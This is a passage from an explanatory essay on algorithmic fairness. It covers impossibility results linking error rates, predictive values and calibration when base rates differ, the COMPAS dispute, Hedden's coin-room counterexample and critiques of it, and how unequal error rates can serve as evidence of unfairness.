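Chouldechova showed that the two sides were asking for things that a tool cannot generally provide together. Her formula links the rates that each side used, and it is a rearrangement of the earlier one for TP/FP. With p for the base rate and 1 − FNR for TPR, that formula is

TP/FP = p/(1 − p) × (1 − FNR)/FPR

TP/FP also equals PPV/(1 − PPV), so

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

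Suppose a tool has a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 30% in two groups of 300 people:

| Group | Base rate | TP | FP | FN | TN | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 105 | 70 | 45 | 80 | 47% |
| B | 40% | 84 | 56 | 36 | 124 | 31% |

A PPV of 60% means two false positives for every three true positives. Group A has more actual positives, so it has more true positives and therefore more false positives. It also has fewer actual negatives, 150 instead of 180, so its false positives are a larger share of its actual negatives.

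Chouldechova proved that if base rates differ and PPV is equal, FPR and FNR cannot both be equal. The result does not determine which of them differs, but it does determine how FPR/TPR compares between groups. With COMPAS's base rates and equal PPV, FPR/TPR has to be 1.63 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. Barenstein's correction of the data lowers both base rates but raises this figure to 1.73, so the 998 surplus recidivists did not cause the conflict.

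An exception occurs when PPV is 100%, because FPR is then zero whatever the base rate. For example, a tool that produces no false positives and identifies half of the actual positives in each group has the same PPV, FPR and FNR across groups.

For tools that do raise false alarms, Chouldechova considers which equality to give up. If COMPAS had the same PPV (59.1%) and false positive rate (23.5%) for black defendants as for white defendants, its false negative rate for black defendants would rise from 28% to about 68%. It would then miss roughly 1,290 of the 1,901 black defendants with a new arrest, instead of 532. She thinks it may sometimes be better to let PPV differ and use a separate cut-off for each race. If black defendants had the same error rates as white defendants, their PPV would be 70%, compared with 59% for white defendants.

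### Risk scores and calibration within groups

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are meant as probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in every group, a share x of the people given risk score x turn out positive. If the score is 0.3, then 30% of the women with that score are positive, and 30% of the men.
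- Balance for the positive class: actual positives have the same average score in every group.
- Balance for the negative class: actual negatives have the same average score in every group.

The two balance conditions are a version of equalized odds for scores. COMPAS scores are not probabilities, so COMPAS can at best satisfy a looser kind of calibration, in which people with the same score have the same rearrest rate regardless of group. Chouldechova uses "calibration" in this sense.

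The proof is short. If ten people have a score of 0.3 and the score is calibrated, three of them are positive, and their scores also add up to three. The same holds at every score, so a group's average score equals its base rate. Let x be the average score of the actual negatives and y that of the actual positives. Then

(1 − p)x + py = p

which rearranges to

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

If y is 0.7, then x must be 0.3 in a group with a base rate of 50% and 0.2 in a group with a base rate of 40%. Groups with different base rates can have the same x and y only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction. So all three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

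The theorem assumes very little about the score. It applies whether the score comes from human judgement or software, and even if the score involves some randomness. It also applies when the scorer knows the true share of positives among people with each combination of recorded characteristics, so estimating those shares more accurately would not resolve the conflict.

Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy all three conditions but do not guarantee that a score will. Giving everyone the base rate as their score then always satisfies them, but such a score cannot distinguish between people. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that if people with identical characteristics must get identical scores, deciding whether an informative fair score exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

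The theorem also applies to yes-or-no predictions if each prediction's score is the actual share of positives among the cases that receive it. Calibration within groups then requires both PPV and NPV to be equal across groups. The tool that never raises a false alarm is not an exception, because if it misses half of the positives in each group, its NPV is lower in the group with the higher base rate.

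McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, gives a more intuitive explanation. Under equalized odds,

gap in selection rates = (TPR − FPR) × gap in base rates

Under equalized odds, two groups have the same TPR and FPR, so the gap in their selection rates equals the gap in their base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). With a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 30%, a 10-point gap in base rates becomes a 4-point gap in selection rates. McNamara treats a score as the chance of a positive decision, so a group's average score is its selection rate. If the score is calibrated, each group's average score also equals its base rate, and the selection rates differ by the full 10 points. An imperfect tool with equalized odds cannot also be calibrated, because its selection rates differ by less than the base rates do. When base rates differ, equalized odds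 and statistical parity are compatible only if TPR equals FPR, in which case the predictions carry no information about the outcome.

### Miconi's three sets

Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of "fairness"*, extended the conflict to a third kind of measure. The measures fall into three sets: the error rates, the predictive values, and the ratio of predicted to actual positives, which is Thorndike's criterion. Miconi assumes that the base rates differ, that the tool makes both kinds of error, and that it does not give everybody the same prediction. Then:

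- If both error rates are equal across groups, PPV, NPV and Thorndike's ratio all differ.
- If both predictive values are equal, FPR, FNR and Thorndike's ratio all differ.
- If Thorndike's ratio is equal, at least one error rate and at least one predictive value differ.

The groups of 300 above illustrate the last case. Both have the same TPR, the same PPV and a Thorndike ratio of 1.17. But their false positive rates differ, and their NPVs are 64% and 78%.

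Miconi's abstract lists perfect and trivial predictors as the only exceptions. The tool that never produces a false positive is also an exception, because its error rates, PPV and Thorndike's ratio are all equal across groups, although it is neither perfect nor trivial. The proof excludes this case by assuming that false positives occur. A trivial tool that flags nobody avoids part of the conflict only because its PPV is undefined, and one that flags everybody still has unequal PPVs.

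### Combinations that remain possible

*Maximal Fairness* (Defrance and De Bie, 2023) identifies which criteria can hold together when base rates differ. It covers seven criteria: statistical parity, equal TPR, equal FPR, equal PPV, equal NPV, equal accuracy and treatment equality (equal FP/FN). The paper calls equal NPV "predictive equality", which is the usual name for equal FPR. It counts a combination as possible if the criteria can hold together over a range of base rates and still leave every cell of the confusion matrices some room to vary.

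All 21 pairs passed this test, but only 5 of the 35 sets of three did, and no set of four. Once the base rates are fixed, two groups have only four counts that can vary, and each independent criterion removes one degree of freedom. Four such criteria would leave none. Here is an example of each successful set, using groups of 300 people with base rates of 50% and 40%:

| Equal in both groups | Group A: TP, FP, FN, TN | Group B: TP, FP, FN, TN |
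|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, TPR, FPR | 60, 60, 90, 90 | 48, 72, 72, 108 |
| TPR, FPR, accuracy | 120, 30, 30, 120 | 96, 36, 24, 144 |
| TPR, PPV, FP/FN | 105, 70, 45, 80 | 84, 56, 36, 124 |
| FPR, NPV, FP/FN | 110, 30, 40, 120 | 72, 36, 48, 144 |
| PPV, NPV, accuracy | 120, 30, 30, 120 | 80, 20, 40, 160 |

The combination in the top row is technically possible, but only if the tool does no better than flagging cases at random. McNamara's formula implies that the tool must flag actual positives and actual negatives equally often, which is 40% of the time in this example.

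The other four combinations allow useful predictions, but two of them require an extra condition. Equalized odds is compatible with equal accuracy only if the tool is right equally often about actual positives and actual negatives. Equal predictive values are compatible with equal accuracy only if PPV equals NPV. The two combinations that include FP/FN have no such condition, because any two of their three equalities imply the third. Swapping the positive and negative classes turns one of these two combinations into the other.

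The second and last rows give a simplified example of the COMPAS dispute. Both tools have the same results in group A and are 80% accurate in both groups, so comparing overall accuracy does not show which is fairer. In group B, the tool with equal error rates flags 132 people, and the tool with equal predictive values flags 100.

These results concern only which combinations of values the counts allow. A classifier may still fail to reach an allowed combination because its inputs contain too little information about the people it classifies.

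### When near-equality is enough

Auditors rarely demand exact equality, so it matters how quickly the conflict fades as the requirements loosen. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if their three conditions hold to within a relative error of ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or the average score of actual positives is at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups. They give

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

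For an error of 1%, f is about 0.105. COMPAS's base rates differ by 12 points, so a score that met all three conditions to within 1% would have to give actual reoffenders an average score of at least 0.895, which is near-perfect prediction. For an error of 5%, f is about 0.32, and the theorem no longer rules anything out for groups 12 points apart. A 5% error may still be impossible, since the formula may be looser than necessary.

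Relaxing just one condition also helps. In the earlier COMPAS example, giving black defendants the same false positive rate and PPV as white defendants meant missing 68% of black reoffenders. Allowing their PPV to be 5 points higher than the white figure lowers that share to 60%, and allowing 12.5 points lowers it to 44%, slightly below the false negative rate for white defendants. Chouldechova plotted the possible combinations and found that even a small tolerance allows a large range of them. Here too, the calculation cannot show whether the COMPAS scores are informative enough to achieve those combinations.

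McNamara's approximate result shows the same loosening for statistical parity. With COMPAS's base rates and a tool with an overall TPR of 70% and FPR of 30%, exact equalized odds would give a gap of 4.8 percentage points in selection rates. If each group's TPR and FPR may differ by up to 5%, relative to the overall rates, McNamara's limits on the gap run from almost zero to 9.6 points.

Miconi recommends improving the predictor, since smaller errors reduce the discrepancies. The identity shows that this works for differences but not always for ratios. With base rates of 50% and 40%, and a false negative rate of 30% in both groups:

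| PPV in both groups | FPR, group A | FPR, group B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46.7% | 31.1% | 15.6 points | 1.5 |
| 80% | 17.5% | 11.7% | 5.8 points | 1.5 |
| 95% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 1.2 points | 1.5 |

A better tool wrongly flags far fewer people in both groups. But as long as it makes some false positives and its PPV and FNR are equal between the groups, an actual negative in group A is still 1.5 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in the other group.

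### A weaker form of calibration

Another way to avoid the conflict is to weaken one of the criteria. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) keep equalized odds and look for a part of calibration that is compatible with it.

Two earlier attempts had failed. The first, Base Rate Tracking, requires the gap between groups' average scores to equal the gap between their base rates. McNamara's formula shows that this cannot work because, under equalized odds, an imperfect predictor's average scores differ by only part of the gap in base rates. The second, Predictive Equity, is the looser kind of calibration described above, which requires people with the same score to be positive equally often in every group. For yes-or-no predictions, it is compatible with equalized odds only if the base rates are equal, the predictions are perfect, or the predictions are all wrong.

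Nielsen and Stewart propose a condition called Spanning, which requires a group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores given to its members. Calibration implies Spanning, because the average of a group's calibrated scores equals its base rate. A tool violates Spanning if, for example, a quarter of a group reoffends but every member has a score above 0.25. We can tell that these scores overstate the group's risk without comparing it with another group.

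In the simplest example, each group has three people. One is positive in group 1 and two are positive in group 2. Every positive has a score of 2/3 and every negative a score of 1/3. Positives therefore have the same average score in both groups, and so do negatives. Each base rate is also within the range of scores. The scores are not calibrated, since everyone with a score of 2/3 is positive, rather than two-thirds of them.

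This example is a fairly easy case because any threshold between the two scores would classify all six people correctly. Their example for yes-or-no predictions has no false positives and identifies half of the positives in each group, which Chouldechova's identity already allows. For yes-or-no predictions, Spanning requires only one positive and one negative prediction in each group.

Nielsen and Stewart accept that Spanning is weak and do not claim it is sufficient for fairness. A company could satisfy it by giving one person a 0 and another a 1, but they reply that doing so carelessly may violate equalized odds, and that nobody can guarantee both conditions without knowing the outcomes. This is true if equalized odds requires exactly equal error rates in a given dataset. But a coin toss satisfies equalized odds on average, and in all but very small groups it will almost certainly produce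 both a 0 and a 1. The two conditions therefore still need a separate requirement that the predictions be useful.

### Unavoidable unfairness or mistaken criteria

Many researchers conclude that some unfairness is unavoidable when base rates differ. Kleinberg and colleagues write that, outside a few special cases, people can reasonably criticise any set of risk scores as biased, whether a person or an algorithm produced it. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* concludes that policymakers must face difficult trade-offs. On this view, the COMPAS dispute was about which unfairness to accept.

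Miconi suggests choosing a criterion according to whose position matters more, the judge's or the defendant's. The legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer supports prioritising innocent defendants, and therefore the false positive rate. Where people can assign a cost to each kind of error, as health services sometimes do, they can compare the costs directly.

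The other reading is that the theorems show a conflict between statistics, not all of which measure fairness. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, points out that talk of a "fairness tradeoff" assumes that both calibration and equal false positive rates capture something important, and rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. Brian Hedden went further in 2021, arguing that none of the prominent statistical criteria except calibration is necessary for fairness. If he is right, a calibrated tool with unequal error rates need not be unfair. Nielsen and Stewart doubt his argument, which relies on predictors that have access to each person's objective chance of being positive, information no real tool has about a defendant.

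The mathematics is compatible with both readings because it shows only that certain equalities cannot hold together. Whether fairness requires each of them is a moral question. Neither reading excuses every gap. Miconi warns against using the theorems to justify obvious injustices, since a particular disparity is not a mathematical artefact just because some measure must be unequal. With COMPAS's base rates, equal PPV requires some imbalance in the error rates, but the number of people the tool wrongly flags also depends on how well it predicts and where its users set the threshold.

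## Whether a fair predictor can have unequal rates

One way to test whether fairness requires a criterion is to look for a clearly fair predictor that violates it. People disagree about whether real predictors are fair, so Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, invents a predictor of coin tosses.

### People, coins and rooms

Each person gets a coin at random, and a second random draw sends each person to room A or room B. The coins have different biases, and each is labeled with its chance of landing heads. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads, with heads as the positive class. The predictor uses the label as the person's risk score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

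In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. For simplicity, the share of coins with a given label that land heads is exactly equal to that label, so 9 of the 12 coins labelled 0.75 land heads.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| TP, FP, FN, TN | 9, 3, 1, 7 | 6, 4, 4, 6 |
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
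| FPR | 30% | 40% |
| FNR | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| NPV | 87.5% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Selection rate | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted per actual positive | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The base rates are equal, so the impossibility theorems do not explain these gaps. Of the eleven criteria that Hedden considers, the predictor violates all but calibration within groups. His argument runs as follows:

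1. If fairness requires a criterion, every fair predictor satisfies it.
2. The predictor that reads the labels is fair.
3. It violates every criterion on the list that uses the four counts, even though base rates are equal.
4. Therefore fairness requires none of those criteria.

Premise 1 only states what "requires" means, and premise 3 is arithmetic. The remaining questions are whether premise 2 is true and how much the conclusion establishes about real predictors.

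Hedden calls a predictor fair if it is not unfair to anybody because of their group. An interviewer who marks people down for poor eye contact may be unfair to them, but not because of their group if eye contact is unrelated to group. The coin predictor ignores the room, and the label cannot stand in for the room because chance alone decided who got which coin. No other rule can be expected to predict as well.

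Equalising the error rates would mean ignoring some of the labels. To match room B's rates of 40%, the predictor could predict tails for a random 37% of the people in room A with 0.75 coins, and heads for a random 30% of those with 0.125 coins. This would double the expected errors in room A from 4 to 8 and help nobody in room B.

### Why the criteria concern expected rates

Hedden applies each criterion to expected rates, because observed rates also depend on luck. In a 2020 guest post on the philosopher Kevin Dorst's blog, Hedden points out that a coin can land tails no matter how strongly it is biased towards heads.

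Even calibration would almost always fail if it referred to observed shares. The share of heads exactly matches the label for all four kinds of coin in only about 1 run in 160. The predictor does the same thing in every run, so it would be odd to call it fair in that one and unfair in the other 159. The counts in the table match the expected results, so its gaps are not due to chance.

Most outcomes people want to predict are not coin tosses. When an outcome has no objective chance, Hedden suggests using the probability that a reasonable person who knew how the algorithm worked would assign to it.

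### Infra-marginality

The gaps arise because room A has clearer cases. Its coins are far from even, while everyone in room B has a coin that is fairly close to even. The predictor uses the same cut-off in both rooms but makes more mistakes in room B, where the cases are harder.

Researchers call this the problem of infra-marginality, which Hedden traces to work by Ian Ayres in 2002 on racial disparities in policing. Marginal people are those near the threshold, and infra-marginal people are those well to one side of it. Error rates include both. If x is each person's true chance of being positive, the expected counts give

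FPR = (sum of 1 − x over everyone above the threshold) / (sum of 1 − x over the whole group)

In room B, the false positive rate has a numerator of 10 × 0.4 = 4 and a denominator of 4 + 10 × 0.6 = 10, so it is 40%. Now suppose 30 people whose coins always land tails join room B. The predictor gets all of them right, so the denominator rises to 40 and the rate falls to 10%. Room B now has a lower rate than room A, although the predictions for the people already there have not changed.

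Some researchers conclude that fairness depends only on marginal cases, so the least suspicious black person a tool flags should be just as suspicious as the least suspicious white person it flags. In the coin example, the lowest label among people predicted heads is 0.75 in room A and 0.6 in room B, but only because nobody in room A has a label between 0.5 and 0.75. Hedden argues that the predictor treats both rooms alike because it applies the same cut-off of 0.5 to each. He acknowledges that it is harder to say who is marginal among real people, because that depends on which features a tool ought to consider.

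### Which way the gaps point

The rooms are unusual, and Hedden concedes that real groups with equal base rates probably have similar spreads of risk. When base rates differ, the gaps often follow a pattern. Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, proves this for scores that meet two conditions:

- People with the same score have the same rate of positive outcomes in both groups, and this rate rises with the score.
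- The groups' scores have a monotone likelihood ratio. To check this, divide the share of one group that has a given score by the share of the other group that has it. The ratio must never fall as the score rises.

At any threshold that divides both groups, the group with the higher base rate then has a higher selection rate, a higher FPR and a lower FNR. Its PPV is at least as high as the other group's, and its NPV is no higher. Here is a simple case, with two groups of 100 people and scores of either 0.8 or 0.2:

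| | Score 0.8 | Score 0.2 | Base rate | FPR | FNR | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group P | 60 people | 40 people | 56% | 27% | 14% | 80% | 80% |
| Group Q | 40 people | 60 people | 44% | 14% | 27% | 80% | 80% |

The theorem also sets a minimum size for some gaps. With COMPAS's base rates, either the false negative rate must be at least 1.31 times as high for white defendants as for black defendants, or the false positive rate must be at least 1.25 times as high for black defendants. The actual ratios are 1.71 and 1.91. Camp found that COMPAS scores roughly meet both conditions, and the gaps in ProPublica's counts are all in the direction the theorem predicts.

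So even a calibrated score would be expected to produce gaps in the direction ProPublica found. The theorem gives only a minimum for their size, so an auditor cannot use it to decide whether 1.91 is larger than it had to be, and Camp warns against using the results to set expected ranges. The calculation also assumes that recorded arrests accurately measure reoffending.

The theorem does not apply to the coin rooms. They fail the second condition because room A has both the highest and the lowest labels. When base rates are equal and the conditions hold, there are no gaps.

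Camp also describes a county where the police arrest many more black residents for minor offences but overlook such offences by white residents. The extra low-risk black defendants could give COMPAS a much higher false positive rate for white defendants than for black defendants. An auditor who relied on that rate would wrongly conclude that white residents, rather than black residents, were suffering discrimination.

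### When somebody acts on the prediction

A natural objection to premise 2 is that nothing depends on the coin predictions, so they could hardly be unfair. Hedden replies that this concedes the premise. If unfairness arises only when somebody acts on a prediction, it is more natural to call the action unfair than the prediction. He also thinks that beliefs can sometimes wrong people by themselves. For example, the black historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at a Washington club in 1995 when a woman took him for a member of staff and asked him to fetch her coat.

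Suppose each false positive in the example costs the person $10. Room A loses $30 and room B loses $40. If each false negative also brings the person an undeserved $10, room A loses $20 overall and room B breaks even. Room B does worse than room A in the first case and better in the second, although the error rates are the same in both. This supports Hedden's claim that no statistical gap always harms the same group, because the harm depends on the consequences of each kind of result.

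Hedden accepts that a fair predictor can have bad effects on a disadvantaged group, and that these may justify changing or abandoning it, but he would often rather intervene elsewhere. For example, a city worried about how congestion charges affect poorer drivers could keep the charge and cut their income tax. However, a company selling risk scores controls neither taxes nor the courts' thresholds. Hedden grants that in such cases changing a fair predictor may be the second-best option.

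Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, also hold that models can be just or unjust independently of the decisions people make with them. But they argue that the norms for models can depend on context. If so, the coin rooms have little bearing on what would be fair in a courtroom, because the example deliberately leaves context out.

### People are not coins

Chance decides who gets which coin, whereas a defendant's record partly reflects how society treats people of the defendant's race. Hedden tries to answer this worry with a second version of the example, which replaces the coins with any behaviour, such as defaulting on a loan, and allows people to have acquired the relevant features unfairly. People are still assigned to the two rooms at random. The rates can still differ between the rooms, but the predictor is not unfair to anyone because of their room.

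That is true, but critics worry that race affects which features people have, and a randomly assigned room has no such effect. Hedden acknowledges the difference and replies that he needs only one fair predictor that violates the criteria.

The best-known reply to him concerns a different issue. In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) point out that a coin's label describes that coin alone, since somebody could find its bias by tossing it a thousand times. A court can't release the same defendant a thousand times, so the developers of a tool like COMPAS have to estimate a defendant's risk from what other defendants did.

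They think this matters morally. An insurer might set a driver's premium using only that driver's record, or using the accidents of other people of the same age and sex. In the second case the driver pays for what strangers did, which conflicts with the principle that people should be treated as individuals. Other considerations can outweigh the principle, as when a doctor in an emergency uses group statistics to choose the treatment most likely to save a patient. But predictions from other people's data need a justification, and Viganò and colleagues suggest that the justification may succeed only if the harm from errors is proportionate across groups. A criterion such as equalized odds could make that harm proportionate.

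The philosopher Frederick Schauer has questioned the underlying distinction, because even a judgement based on one person's record relies on generalisations. Viganò and colleagues reply that generalising from a driver's own past still differs from generalising from other drivers.

Their reply does limit what one counterexample can prove. They compare it to finding a healthy red whale, which refutes the claim that all healthy whales are blue, though another kind of whale might still need to be blue to be healthy. In the same way, the coin rooms refute the claim that fairness always requires equal false positive rates, but fairness might still require them when courts predict crime. In *People are not coins*, a summary of the paper, Hertweck (2023) accepts Hedden's argument and disputes only its relevance to people who build machine-learning systems.

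The positive half of the reply is much weaker. It shows that equalized odds might be necessary for predictions about people, but gives little reason to think that it is. Equal error rates would not make a tool rely any less on other people's data, so a defendant who objects to being judged by strangers' records would have the same objection even if the error rates were equal for both races.

Hedden's conclusion, though limited, matters in practice because evaluators typically treat each criterion as necessary for fairness, according to Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*. The conclusion still allows unequal rates to count as evidence of unfairness.

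### Long's case against equal false positive rates

Long reaches a similar conclusion about false positive rates without assuming known chances. In his example, a fallible teacher marks papers from two sections of a course. Each paper truly deserves an A or a B, with B as the positive class. Section 2 happens to have more papers that deserve a B.

| | TP | FP | FN | TN | FPR | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
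| Section 1 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 18 | 10% | 80% | 90% |
| Section 2 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 40% | 80% | 60% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that true A students in his section were four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long agrees that Filbert has suffered an error but sees no unfairness to section 2. The teacher would have marked the paper the same way in section 1, and a B is wrong 20% of the time in both sections. The argument has three steps:

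1. A higher false positive rate gives members of a group no reason to wish they belonged to another group.
2. Without such a reason, they cannot complain of unfairness on the basis of that rate.
3. If nobody can make that complaint, a gap in the rate is not enough to make the procedure unfair to the group.

Long describes the marking as calibrated, but that is true only of the Bs. The As are right 90% of the time in section 1 and 60% of the time in section 2. The example is easily repaired by making the As in section 2 right 90% of the time too. The teacher would then give about 24 Bs there, and the false positive rate would be 49% instead of 40%. The gap between the sections would be larger, and Filbert's position would be the same.

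To equalize the rates, the teacher would have to raise grades in section 2 or lower them in section 1, and Long sees no reason of fairness to do either. He also imagines a programme that gives cash to defendants at high risk of rearrest. Equal false positive rates would then require a higher threshold for black defendants, so some of them would get nothing while white defendants with the same risk got money.

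For Long, fairness depends on the thresholds, which should reflect how good or bad each result is. In a simple model that maximises expected value, with v for the value of each result, the best threshold is

(v_TN − v_FP) / ((v_TN − v_FP) + (v_TP − v_FN))

If correct predictions are worth 0, a false positive −3 and a false negative −1, the threshold for a positive prediction is a probability of 3/4. Jail before trial may do more harm to black defendants and their communities, and that greater harm, rather than the higher base rate, could justify a higher threshold for them. He also allows that false positives may do more damage where they are common, because a community suffers when many of its members are jailed needlessly.

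Long suggests that a gap in false positive rates seems unfair because people are thinking of cases without uncertainty. Suppose a trip has 120 places, and 50 men and 100 women are known to be eligible. A fair lottery gives each person a 20% chance of missing out, so men and women have equal rates of wrongful exclusion. A court cannot hold such a lottery because it does not know which defendants will not reoffend.

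This explains why courts cannot aim directly at equal rates, but it does not fully answer Filbert. He measures his risk among true A students in his section, which gives 40%, while Long measures it among students who got a B, which gives 20%. Filbert belongs to both groups, so the argument is incomplete without a reason to prefer the second.

### The label or the toss

The same choice arises in the coin rooms. Loi, a co-author of the coins paper, has defended with other colleagues a principle that makes the choice clear. Under this principle, some features of people justify unequal outcomes, and a decision rule is unfair if people who are equal in those features have different statistical prospects of benefit or harm.

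Whether the rooms are a counterexample depends on which fact about a person should justify different treatment. If it is the label, the coin predictor is fair, because it treats everyone with the same label alike. If it is how the coin lands, a rule that acts on the predictions is unfair, because people whose coins land tails have a 30% chance of a wrong prediction in room A and a 40% chance in room B.

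A 2023 paper in *Synthese* defends a revised version of equalized odds that classes people by what is already true of them when the decision is made, not by how things turn out later. Someone with a 0.6 coin then counts as a heads risk even if the coin lands tails. The coin predictor identifies every such person correctly, so both of its error rates are zero in both rooms, and the case is no longer a counterexample. Filbert's complaint still holds under the revised measure, because his paper deserved an A before the teacher read it.

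The revision also addresses injustice more directly than the coins paper does. Poverty and discrimination can make people look riskier than they are. COMPAS's user guide describes some risk factors as measuring a person's "level of legitimate economic opportunity", so a low-risk defendant from a poor area may look like a high-risk one. Under the revised criterion, this is unfair if it happens more often in one group.

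Nobody can check the revised criterion with the four counts. Court records show who had a new arrest, not what each defendant's risk was on the day of the hearing. The defence in *Synthese* accepts that people cannot always know whether a procedure is fair. Hedden's conclusion about the ordinary criteria therefore largely stands, since an auditor cannot calculate the version that his example does not refute. The revised criterion also conflicts with calibration in most cases where base rates differ.

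### The criterion that Hedden spares

Calibration within groups is the only criterion that the coin predictor satisfies, and Hedden thinks that fairness may require it. Without it, the same score would indicate different risks for different groups. He would keep it even if that meant letting a predictor use group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a coin with a 10% chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 30% chance. Then only a predictor that uses the room can be calibrated within groups.

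Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that real people belong to many groups at once. In this example everyone has a risk score of 8, the eight kinds of people are equally common, and the figures are the shares who turn out positive:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

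A score of 8 corresponds to an 80% risk for black people and for white people, for both age groups, and for every combination of race and age. But among people with that score, the average risk is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women.

Emily is a white woman of 20 with a score of 8. Her risk is 80% if we consider her as a white person or as a 20-year-old, 67.5% as a woman, and 70% as a young white woman. We cannot tell from equal figures for black and white people which of these is right for her. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it has been a difficulty for theories of probability since the nineteenth century.

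Checking calibration in more groups helps but does not remove the difficulty. Only a perfect predictor can be calibrated in every group, because an imperfect one is miscalibrated for the group of people it gets wrong. Hu adds that anyone who knew the right group for each person could look up that group's risk and would not need calibration as a safeguard. The problem is not visible in the coin-room example because the people in it have no features except a room and a label, and the label is each person's true chance.

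A defender of calibration could say that it protects people only from unfairness based on race, or on whichever other grouping the auditor checks. Hu replies that a judge who acts on Emily's score alone does not treat her as a white person any more than as a woman or a 20-year-old. The statistics cannot show which group, if any, explains her treatment.

Benjamin Eva had already challenged calibration with an example about drivers. A predictor assigns a risk of 1/20 to drivers with good credit and 1/10 to those with bad credit. The true rates are 3/80 for all young drivers, 1/40 for old drivers with good credit, and 1/20 for old drivers with bad credit. At the lower score, old drivers are safer than young ones, and at the higher score they are more dangerous. Eva considers the predictor fair because the errors offset each other. Hu doubts this, since an old driver with good credit gains nothing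 when, among drivers with bad credit, the old are treated better than the young.

She objects only to the claim that calibrated scores mean the same thing for individuals, which is the usual reason for ranking calibration above the other criteria. She leaves open that calibration could be justified in another way, such as by helping auditors look for a kind of unfairness that statistics alone do not define.

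## What a gap in rates is evidence of

A gap in rates can be evidence of unfairness even if fairness does not require equal rates. Fleisher compares it to a suspect's fingerprints on a murder weapon, which are evidence of guilt even though murderers can wear gloves and somebody may have stolen the weapon to frame its owner. Similarly, a fair predictor can have unequal rates, as in the coin rooms, and an unfair one can have equal rates. How strong the evidence is depends on what else the auditor knows.

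### Background knowledge

Further information can undercut this evidence by showing that a fair tool would also have had the gap. Suppose people use a credit score to judge whether they can afford a loan. Fleisher expects a fair score to be calibrated within groups, so that it is equally informative for black and white users. If repayment rates differ between the groups, a calibrated but imperfect score will have unequal false positive rates, so the gap is not evidence of unfairness.

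Whether a gap is evidence of unfairness also depends on what happens to the people in each cell. Fleisher borrows a case from Clinton Castro in which a court gives vouchers for anger management counselling to defendants at high risk of violence while on bail. Men are much more likely to be violent, so the false positive rate is higher for men. But these false positives are peaceful men who get free counselling, and few people would call that an injustice to men.

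Other evidence can also outweigh a result without undercutting it. Fleisher counts COMPAS's calibration as some evidence that it is fair, but gives more weight to its unequal false positive rates because a false positive can mean needless time in jail.

This verdict is hard to reconcile with the one about credit scores. COMPAS is also roughly calibrated, and rearrest rates also differ, so by the same reasoning its gap should be no evidence against it. The difference is that Fleisher is criticizing the whole criminal justice system, including the policing and economic conditions behind the difference in rearrest rates. In a just society, Fleisher argues, a fair score could be calibrated and have equal false positive rates. The gap is therefore much better evidence against the system than against the software.

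Treating a gap as evidence also explains why closing it may achieve nothing. COMPAS would have equal false positive rates if it wrongly flagged another 318 white defendants, but the 805 black defendants it wrongly flagged would be no better off. Fleisher calls such changes "news management" because they alter the evidence without affecting its cause.

### The same gap in two settings

Bayes' theorem makes the role of background knowledge precise:

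odds of unfairness after seeing the gap = odds before × (chance of the gap if the tool is unfair / chance of the gap if it is fair)

Suppose an auditor finds a 20-point gap in false positive rates between two groups in each of two medical screening tools. The first tool screens for an illness that is equally common and equally easy to detect in both groups. The second screens for an illness that is much more common in one group. Here, a tool is "unfair" if its developers neglected one group when they built it. All the likelihoods in this example are invented.

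| | Similar groups | Different base rates |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the gap if the tool is unfair | 40% | 75% |
| Chance of the gap if the tool is fair | 2% | 60% |
| First chance divided by second | 20 | 1.25 |
| Probability of unfairness before the audit | 20% | 20% |
| Probability of unfairness after the audit | 83% | 24% |

In the first setting, a fair tool would rarely have such a gap, so the auditor should be reasonably sure that something is wrong. In the second, most fair tools would have one, so the auditor learns very little from it.

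If the audit had found no such gap, the probability of unfairness would have fallen only to about 13% or 14% in either setting, because an unfair tool can easily pass. Fleisher cites an example from Benjamin Eva in which a bank scores applicants by postcode alone to turn away black applicants. The score is still calibrated within both groups if black and white residents of the same postcode default equally often.

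An auditor could reasonably estimate how often a fair tool has the gap by simulating a well-made tool on groups with known risks. It is harder to estimate how often an unfair tool has it, because a tool can be unfair in many ways. Two competent auditors could therefore draw different conclusions from the same gap.

### The balance between false positives and false negatives

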